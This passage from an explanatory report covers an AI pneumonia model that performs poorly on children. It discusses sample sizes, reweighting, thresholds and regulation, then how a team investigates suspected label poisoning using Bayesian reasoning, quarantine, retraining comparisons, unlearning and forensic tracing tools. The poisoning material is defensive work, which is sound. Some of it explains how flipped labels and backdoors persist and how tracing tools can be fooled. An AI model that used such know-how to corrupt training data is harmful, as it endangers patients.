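The margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way with 20 sick children and about 5 with 200, so testing ten times as many children makes the result only about three times as precise.

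The formula is crude for small samples. If the model finds 17 of 20 sick children, the upper end of the range is 101%, which is impossible. A Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 64% to 95%. So the model could be excellent, or it could miss more than a third of sick children.

Only young patients with pneumonia count towards n for sensitivity. The 38,000 X-rays include 1,900 of patients under 20, and about 190 of those have a pneumonia label. If the team puts 15% of its data in the test set, it will have about 28 young patients with pneumonia and a margin of 13 points. Moving all 190 into the test set would cut the margin to about 5 points but leave none for training. Specificity is easier to measure because most young patients don't have pneumonia. The 15% test set would contain about 256 young patients without it, enough for a margin of under 4 points if the true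 specificity is 90%.

Narrower age bands make error estimates even less reliable because each band contains fewer cases. The test set would have around 57 children under 2, perhaps 6 of them with pneumonia. A model that misses 40% of pneumonia cases in this age group would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 6.

Comparing two groups takes even more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% in adults to 75% in children, the team needs about 250 people with pneumonia in each group. If it tested only 28 young patients with pneumonia, finding "no significant difference" from adults would be very weak evidence that sensitivity is the same in both groups.

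### Collecting the missing X-rays

The best remedy is usually to collect more data from the missing patients, but there may not be much to collect. AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* describes a 2026 study of 203 public collections. A third had no age information, and in the rest, fewer than 2% of the patients were children.

The team will therefore probably have to find hospitals willing to share their images. This can be slow. If a hospital takes 20 chest X-rays a week and 12.5% of the patients have pneumonia, collecting 200 pneumonia cases will take 80 weeks.

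New data can also cause a problem if all the children come from one hospital and all the adults from others, because the model may guess the label from clues to an image's source, as with the COVID-19 collections. The team should look for several hospitals that can each supply images of both sick and healthy children, and preferably of some adults too. It should also agree with them in advance on what counts as pneumonia.

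### Reweighting the existing X-rays

While it waits, the team can make better use of the young patients it already has. Reweighting makes some X-rays count more than others during training, so that the weighted data have the right age mix. The weight for each age group is:

weight = share of future patients / share of training data

The weight is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for patients under 20 and 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, for everyone else. A mistake on a young patient's X-ray then counts 76 times as much as a mistake on an adult's, so training adjusts the model far more to avoid it.

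The price is a smaller effective sample size, which is the number of X-rays from the new hospital that would give equally precise results:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= 38,000² / (1,900 × 16² + 36,100 × 0.21²) ≈ 2,960

After reweighting, the team's 38,000 X-rays estimate an average, such as an error rate, about as precisely as 2,960 equally weighted X-rays would, mostly because 1,900 images now carry 80% of the weight. The formula for this effective sample size applies to averages, so it gives only a rough idea of how well a model will learn.

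Splitting the young group makes the weights more accurate but more extreme. With the proportions in the table above, children under 2 would get a weight of 30 and patients aged 2 to 19 a weight of 12.5. The effective sample size would fall to just under 2,500.

Weighting cannot make up for an age group missing from the training data. If there were no children under 2, the formula would divide by zero, and the team would have no records to weight. Broad age bands can hide this problem. If all 1,900 young patients were teenagers, a weight of 16 would make their records count more in training without adding any information about babies.

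Reweighting by age also assumes that age is the main difference. It won't correct for the new hospital's milder cases unless the team includes severity in the weights. Reweighting may also do little for a large neural network that can memorise the whole training set, because once the model gets every training X-ray right, there are no mistakes left for the weights to enlarge.

The biggest danger for this team is that reweighting amplifies bad labels. Suppose 100 of the 1,900 young patients have false labels, whether through poisoning or honest error. Without weights, those 100 make up 0.26% of the training data. With a weight of 16, they make up 4.2% of the total weight. The proportion of false labels among young patients hasn't changed, but each one now counts 16 times as much in training. The team should have experts reread the young patients' X-rays and check their labels before giving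 them extra weight, which is realistic for only 1,900 images.

### Retraining, new thresholds and age limits

Once the team has some trustworthy children's X-rays, it can either continue training the adult model on them or train a new model on adults and children together. The CT study described earlier gives some support for the second option, since the model trained on both groups did well at every age. Continuing from the adult model takes fewer images, but with only a few hundred, the model may memorise them. It can also get worse at reading adults' X-rays. The team has to test the retrained model again on both groups.

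The team can instead leave the model alone and change the score at which it flags a child's X-ray, which takes less work. This works if the model ranks sick children above healthy ones but gives them all scores that are too high or too low. If the ranking itself is poor, a new threshold only exchanges one kind of error for another. Agarwal and colleagues' higher threshold for children reduced false alarms but also missed more disease. However, Khattak and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can lead to alarm fatigue and possibly worse outcomes for patients. The team also needs X-rays from enough sick children to choose the threshold, and from others to test it.

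A new threshold could also hide poisoning. In the earlier example, changing 75% of children's pneumonia labels cut their scores to a quarter. Lowering their threshold from 30% to 7.5% would restore the original decisions, so the team might never find the false labels. The team should therefore find out why children's scores are low before correcting for them.

Alderman and colleagues recommend that teams document any thresholds that differ between groups, along with the reasons. They do not endorse "fairness methods", such as techniques that train a model to perform more equally across groups, because researchers are still debating whether these methods are valid.

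The team can also restrict the model to adults. This is the only remedy the team can apply immediately and without children's data, and it is probably the right choice until the other remedies have worked. However, it leaves children without the tool and depends on staff knowing about the limit and following it. Software can enforce the limit by refusing X-rays of younger patients, but only if it receives the correct age.

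A limit such as "not for paediatric use" is ambiguous, because doctors usually mean patients under 18 while the FDA's definition for devices goes up to 21. The FDA recommends dividing these patients into newborns, infants, children and adolescents. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* (Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues, 2025) looked at 101 high-risk devices that the FDA had reported to Congress as paediatric. Only 7.9% used the recommended age ranges, and about half were for patients aged 18 and over. These were medical devices in general, so the figures for AI may differ. An exact limit, such as "for patients aged 18 or over", avoids the ambiguity.

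### What the FDA and the EU expect

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA recommended that the labelling of an AI-enabled device, which includes its user manual, should describe where the development data came from, how many patients they cover and their demographic make-up. The labelling should also give the model's performance by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and type of equipment, with confidence intervals for all estimates. If users can choose between several thresholds, it should give subgroup results for each one where applicable. It should also state known limitations, such as a training set with only a few examples of a rare form of a disease.

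The FDA also wants to see how companies handled the data. Its draft covers collection, annotation, the reference standard and data independence for both training and test sets, according to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*. A company that followed the draft would have to disclose that it had tested its model on only 20 sick children.

The FDA guidance isn't mandatory or final. It describes ways to meet existing legal requirements. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put it on the lower-priority "B-list", for documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it had become a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

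Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor, as most diagnostic software does. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and the data must take account of the place and setting of use. Developers must also look for possible biases and gaps in the data.

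Like the STANDING Together recommendations, Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently". But it lets developers meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so an adults-only dataset isn't ruled out if another includes children.

Article 10 doesn't yet bind medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it will apply to them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone planning to sell a device in Europe should check which date applies. Petersen and colleagues note that a system can win approval and still be less safe than it could have been, so neither set of rules should be treated as a guarantee of safety.

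### How many cleared devices report testing on children?

*US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (December 2024) examined the approval documents of AI devices that reached the US market by March 2024. According to *Only 20% of AI devices for children used pediatric data to train*, in Becker's Hospital Review, 149 of the 876 devices (17%) had labels that explicitly allowed use in children, and only 19% of those 149, about 28 devices, explicitly reported using children's data. The headline refers to training, but the researchers looked for children in the validation data, which here means the data used to test the finished device.

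A later study, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found only 42 devices (4.4%) labelled for patients aged 0 to 17, five of them exclusively for children. It covered devices authorised up to June 2024, so its device list should be almost the same as the earlier study's. The gap between 17% and 4.4% probably comes from how the researchers interpreted the labels, and neither figure should be treated as exact. *Beyond the label* (2026), a Baylor College of Medicine commentary on the second study, notes that nearly 60% of all the devices gave no information about patients' ages.

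These counts are already dated. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) counts 1,357 authorised devices by early December 2025, about 400 more than the paediatric studies covered. Only 2.5% of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time, so thin evidence isn't only a problem for children. The 42 devices labelled for children had registered trials more often than the rest, at 14.3% compared with 2.2%.

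A company may have tested a device on children without saying so. Baylor College of Medicine supports requiring manufacturers to state whether a device is intended for children and whether they included children in its validation. This would be a clear improvement, but a company could truthfully say it included children after testing the device on only three 17-year-olds. Before buying a pneumonia model, a children's hospital should ask how many patients with pneumonia the company tested it on in each age band, and how many of those cases the model missed.

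## Weighing the evidence and responding to suspected tampering

Suppose experts have reread Hospital C's X-rays and confirmed that about 150 of the "no pneumonia" labels are wrong. The team has also found that its copy of the label file differs from the one the hospital exported, with no explanation for the edit in the logs. Either finding could have an innocent cause, but together they look more suspicious.

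### Combining two weak clues

Bayes' rule is a standard way to update a probability with new evidence. An investigator starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of tampering before seeing the clues, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is if somebody tampered with the data than if nobody did.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 50, wrong labels are five times as likely under tampering, and an unexplained edit after export is ten times as likely:

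1/50 × 5 × 10 = 1

The calculation gives a 50% chance of tampering, which is probably too high because it treats the clues as independent. The table uses 510 imaginary batches that all look as strange as Hospital C's to show the problem.

| | Tampering | Honest labelling errors | Unusual patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All batches | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| Batches with many wrong labels | 9 | 90 | 0 |
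| Wrong labels and an unexplained edit, if the clues are independent | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong labels and an unexplained edit, if one fault often causes both | 6 | 30 | 0 |

Wrong labels appear in 90% of the tampered batches and 18% of the others, which gives the factor of five. That factor comes entirely from ruling out the 400 batches that merely have unusual patients. Wrong labels are just as common under honest error as under tampering, so they don't help the team distinguish between those two.

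An unexplained edit appears in about 67% of the tampered batches and 6.7% of the others (roughly 33 out of 500). If those 33 are spread evenly, only 6 of the 90 batches with honest errors have one, and the odds that a batch with wrong labels and an unexplained edit was tampered with are even. But a faulty import script could change labels and leave an unexplained edit at the same time. If 30 of the 33 edits happened that way, an edit is only twice as likely in a tampered batch as in one with honest errors, and the odds of tampering are 6 to 30, or a probability of about 17%.

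Evidence for an innocent cause lowers the odds of tampering. Suppose the team finds similar errors in two other batches that went through the same script, and judges this ten times as likely under a software fault as under tampering. The odds of tampering then fall from 1 to 5 back to the original 1 to 50.

The prior odds are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows how often people tamper with medical training data. The lack of confirmed cases suggests that tampering is rare, but some cases may have gone unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, though this is expert judgement about hypothetical attacks. With the original ratios of five and ten, prior odds of 1 to 500 give a 9% chance of tampering, and prior odds of 1 to 10 give 83%. Teams should report a range like this, not a single figure.

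### Which mistake is worse?

If the team mistakes poisoning for patient mismatch, it will keep the false labels. It may even give them extra weight to try to help children, and the model will then miss more sick children. Mistaking poisoning for an honest error does less damage to the model, since the team would correct the labels either way, but the attacker would still have access and could poison the data again.

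If the team mistakes a mismatch for poisoning, it may throw out data from 1,600 of its 3,500 young patients, possibly including nearly all of its toddlers. It may also accuse innocent people. Since this edit happened after export, blaming Hospital C would probably be wrong even if the team were certain of tampering.

The team doesn't need the same confidence for every step. The confirmed errors need correcting whatever caused them, while the chance of tampering affects how far the team should trust the rest of the batch. Setting the rest aside is worthwhile if:

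p × H > (1 − p) × C

If training on tampered data would do nine times as much harm as setting good data aside for a while, the team should set the batch aside whenever the probability of tampering is above 10%, so a probability of 17% is enough. An accusation is much harder to take back than a decision to set data aside. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as failing to make a true one, the team should be more than 95% sure before making it.

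### Saving the evidence and isolating the batch

If hospitals are already using the model, they should stop relying on it for patients under 20 while the team investigates. They can easily reverse this decision if the model turns out to be fine.

Before anyone corrects a label, the team should preserve the label file as it arrived, the images, the access logs, the training code and settings, and every saved version of the model. It should copy the logs first because some systems overwrite old entries automatically. Someone outside the team should hold a read-only copy of everything, since the person who made the edit may be on the team.

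The NSA guidance advises organisations not to store suspicious data found in checks before data enter a system, presumably to keep bad data out of training. A locked copy that no training program can reach is consistent with that aim and preserves the evidence.

Next, the team should switch off any automatic retraining and quarantine the whole batch, keeping it out of all training. Removing only the 150 labels known to be wrong could leave other problems behind. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails to remove a backdoor if some poison remains in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again.

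### Retraining with and without Hospital C

To see how the batch affects the model, the team should train several versions on different data and compare them on X-rays with trusted labels. Training twice on the same data can give slightly different models, so each version needs several runs. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering out poisoned data, shows how to make the comparison fair. It uses the same settings and matched random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of training) across three runs, and controls for the effect of having less data.

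For Hospital C, the results might look like this invented example:

| Training data | Pneumonia missed, under 20 | Pneumonia missed, 20 or over |
|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 X-rays, labels as received | 35% | 15% |
| Without Hospital C's 2,000 X-rays | 30% | 15% |
| Without 2,000 X-rays of similar ages from elsewhere | 42% | 15% |
| All 40,000, with Hospital C's labels corrected | 18% | 15% |

Removing Hospital C helps only slightly, because the model loses both the false labels and 1,600 young patients. With 200 sick young patients in the test, a 5-point improvement could easily be chance. Correcting the labels reduces missed pneumonia by 17 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. This last version is the most informative because it uses the same images and patients as the first, so only the labels can explain the difference.

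Retraining measures the batch's influence on the model, not anybody's intent, because a clerk's mistake and a saboteur's edit can produce identical files.

Retraining on 40,000 X-rays is affordable, but retraining larger models can be very expensive. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without fully retraining it. *MUBox* (2025) tested several of these methods on an image model trained with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels. Two methods kept the model accurate but failed to remove the poison, and a third made the model less accurate when there were 5,000 flipped labels. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, cites similar failures across several kinds of attack and model.

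Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method for cases in which a team has found only part of the poison. Their method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. It may eventually be useful for models that are too expensive to retrain, but a medical team that can afford to retrain on checked data should do so.

### Other models, older versions and the people affected

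The team should list every other model that used Hospital C's batch. The NSA warns that bad data can also compromise models built on top of an affected one. The team should check any threshold it chose using the batch and recalculate the scores from any test set that included part of the batch.

The team can then restore a version that it has verified. An older model may also be compromised, because the tampering may have started before anyone noticed it. The team should choose a version whose training data it can account for, then test that version on trusted X-rays from each age group. A version from before Hospital C joined would have been trained on few children's X-rays, so it may be suitable only for adults.

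The labels may be easier to restore than the model. If Hospital C still has its original export and the file matches the hash calculated at export, the team can replace the altered labels with the originals. Experts should still reread a sample, in case the original labels were wrong.

Those who need to know include Hospital C, every hospital using an affected model, and any regulator that requires a report. If the model has already cleared children's X-rays, the hospitals using it should consider having radiologists recheck those X-rays. The team should tell them only what it has confirmed, such as "150 labels changed after export, and we don't yet know why". If an insider may be responsible, the team should contact the hospital's security officer before contacting the people who handle the labels.

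### Tracing a mistake back to its source

Researchers have also developed tools that start from one of the model's mistakes and search for the training data that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such tool for poisoned neural networks. It groups training records by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximately unlearns one group at a time. If the mistake remains, the tool rules out that group. It repeats this until it can't rule out any more records.

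Across six types of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the records the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. None of the data were medical. Shan and colleagues also tested it on 100 ordinary mistakes from each of several models, and it correctly attributed none of them to poisoning. But those mistakes didn't come from a batch of honest labelling errors, which the tool could easily mistake for poison because removing the batch would also correct the model's mistake.

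Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a "false flag", a mistake designed to make the tool implicate an innocent data provider. They recommend assigning blame only with reliable provenance records and human confirmation.

Later work traces mistakes to contributors as well as records, which is closer to what a team would want to know about Hospital C. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, look at how each training example pushes the model's parameters. If the model misses a child's pneumonia, their method measures how closely each training X-ray's push matches one that would make the model more confident in its wrong answer. It then averages the highest scores from each contributor:

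contributor's score = (sum of its k highest similarity scores) / k

Averaging over all 2,000 of Hospital C's X-rays could hide the effect of 150 false labels, so the method uses only the top few (k). On CIFAR-10, k = 32 worked well. The table shows how many malicious contributors the method identified on that dataset, out of ten contributors in total.

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
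|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Altered images aimed at chosen targets | 50.0% | 0% |

The subgroup attack most resembles the one suspected at Hospital C, and the method often missed it when several contributors took part. The method almost never flagged an honest contributor in these tests, but Rose and colleagues gave the contributors very similar mixes of data. An honest children's hospital would probably score much higher than the others whenever the model made a mistake about a child, because its X-rays would be the most similar to the child's.

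*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this problem. If an attacker wants the model to answer "no pneumonia", honest hospitals with many "no pneumonia" labels will also have pushed it towards that answer. The method therefore scores each hospital twice, once on the input the attacker targeted and once on an input the attacker didn't target. An honest hospital with many such labels should score high on both, while an attacker should score high only on the targeted one.

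This method suits backdoors and attacks on a few chosen inputs, and it worked on five standard datasets, none of them medical. It would be less reliable at Hospital C, where an insider's 150 false labels would be mixed with 1,750 correct "no pneumonia" labels. Those correct labels could give the hospital a high score on both inputs, so the method might clear it. Jia and colleagues also found that Shan and colleagues' tool performed less well on unbalanced data, which is a serious drawback in medicine because most diseases are uncommon.

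These tools need records from training, which a hospital that buys a finished model usually won't have. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that tracing in federated learning typically relies on stored gradients, the numbers that describe each adjustment to the model's parameters. It adds that researchers have begun tracing language models' errors to poisoned documents the models looked up, but this doesn't work for models that don't look anything up. A team that wants to trace mistakes later should save intermediate versions of its model during training.

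### What EU and US rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. It requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, according to the full text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the measures should suit the system's risks and context. A company therefore has to plan its response as well as its defences, but the article sets no fixed list of tests to pass.

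*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects the Act's robustness rules to problems such as noise and shifts in the data, and its cybersecurity rules to deliberate attacks such as poisoning. It also identifies legal shortcomings in both sets of rules. A company that can't tell whether Hospital C's labels result from an error or an attack should assume that both sets apply.

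Article 15 doesn't bind medical devices yet. The EU has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval. Article 15 will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. The data requirements in Article 10 should apply from the same date because they are in the same part of the Act.

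The US FDA's non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats that companies should consider. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the FDA's approach to AI devices focuses on gradual loss of performance more than on resistance to attack. They want regulators to require poisoning tests before a device reaches the market and set up a system for reporting suspected attacks. A reporting system would be particularly useful because it could eventually give teams a better estimate of the prior odds.

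### If nobody finds the cause

Even if the logs are gone and nobody who handled the file knows what happened, the team can still use Hospital C's X-rays once experts have corrected the labels and checked the images, the patients' ages and how the hospital selected the patients. If nobody can do these checks, the batch should stay out of training, even if it contains most of the children in the team's data.

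In that case, the team should limit the model to adults until they have enough trustworthy X-rays from other children's hospitals. Meanwhile, they could run the model on children's X-rays without showing doctors the results, and compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. This would build a trusted test set without putting children at risk from the model's mistakes.

The team should also fix weaknesses an attacker could have used. It can restrict who may edit labels, replace shared passwords, and require a signature on every new delivery. These steps would also help prevent honest errors, so they are worth taking even if tampering is unlikely.

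The model's documentation should describe the cause as unresolved. "No evidence of tampering" would be misleading after an unexplained edit, and "suspected poisoning" could damage Hospital C's reputation even though the edit happened after its data left the hospital. The team should record what would reopen the case, such as a recovered log or a second unexplained edit. Hospital C can keep contributing in the meantime, as long as paediatric radiologists reread a random sample from each new delivery before the team trains on it.
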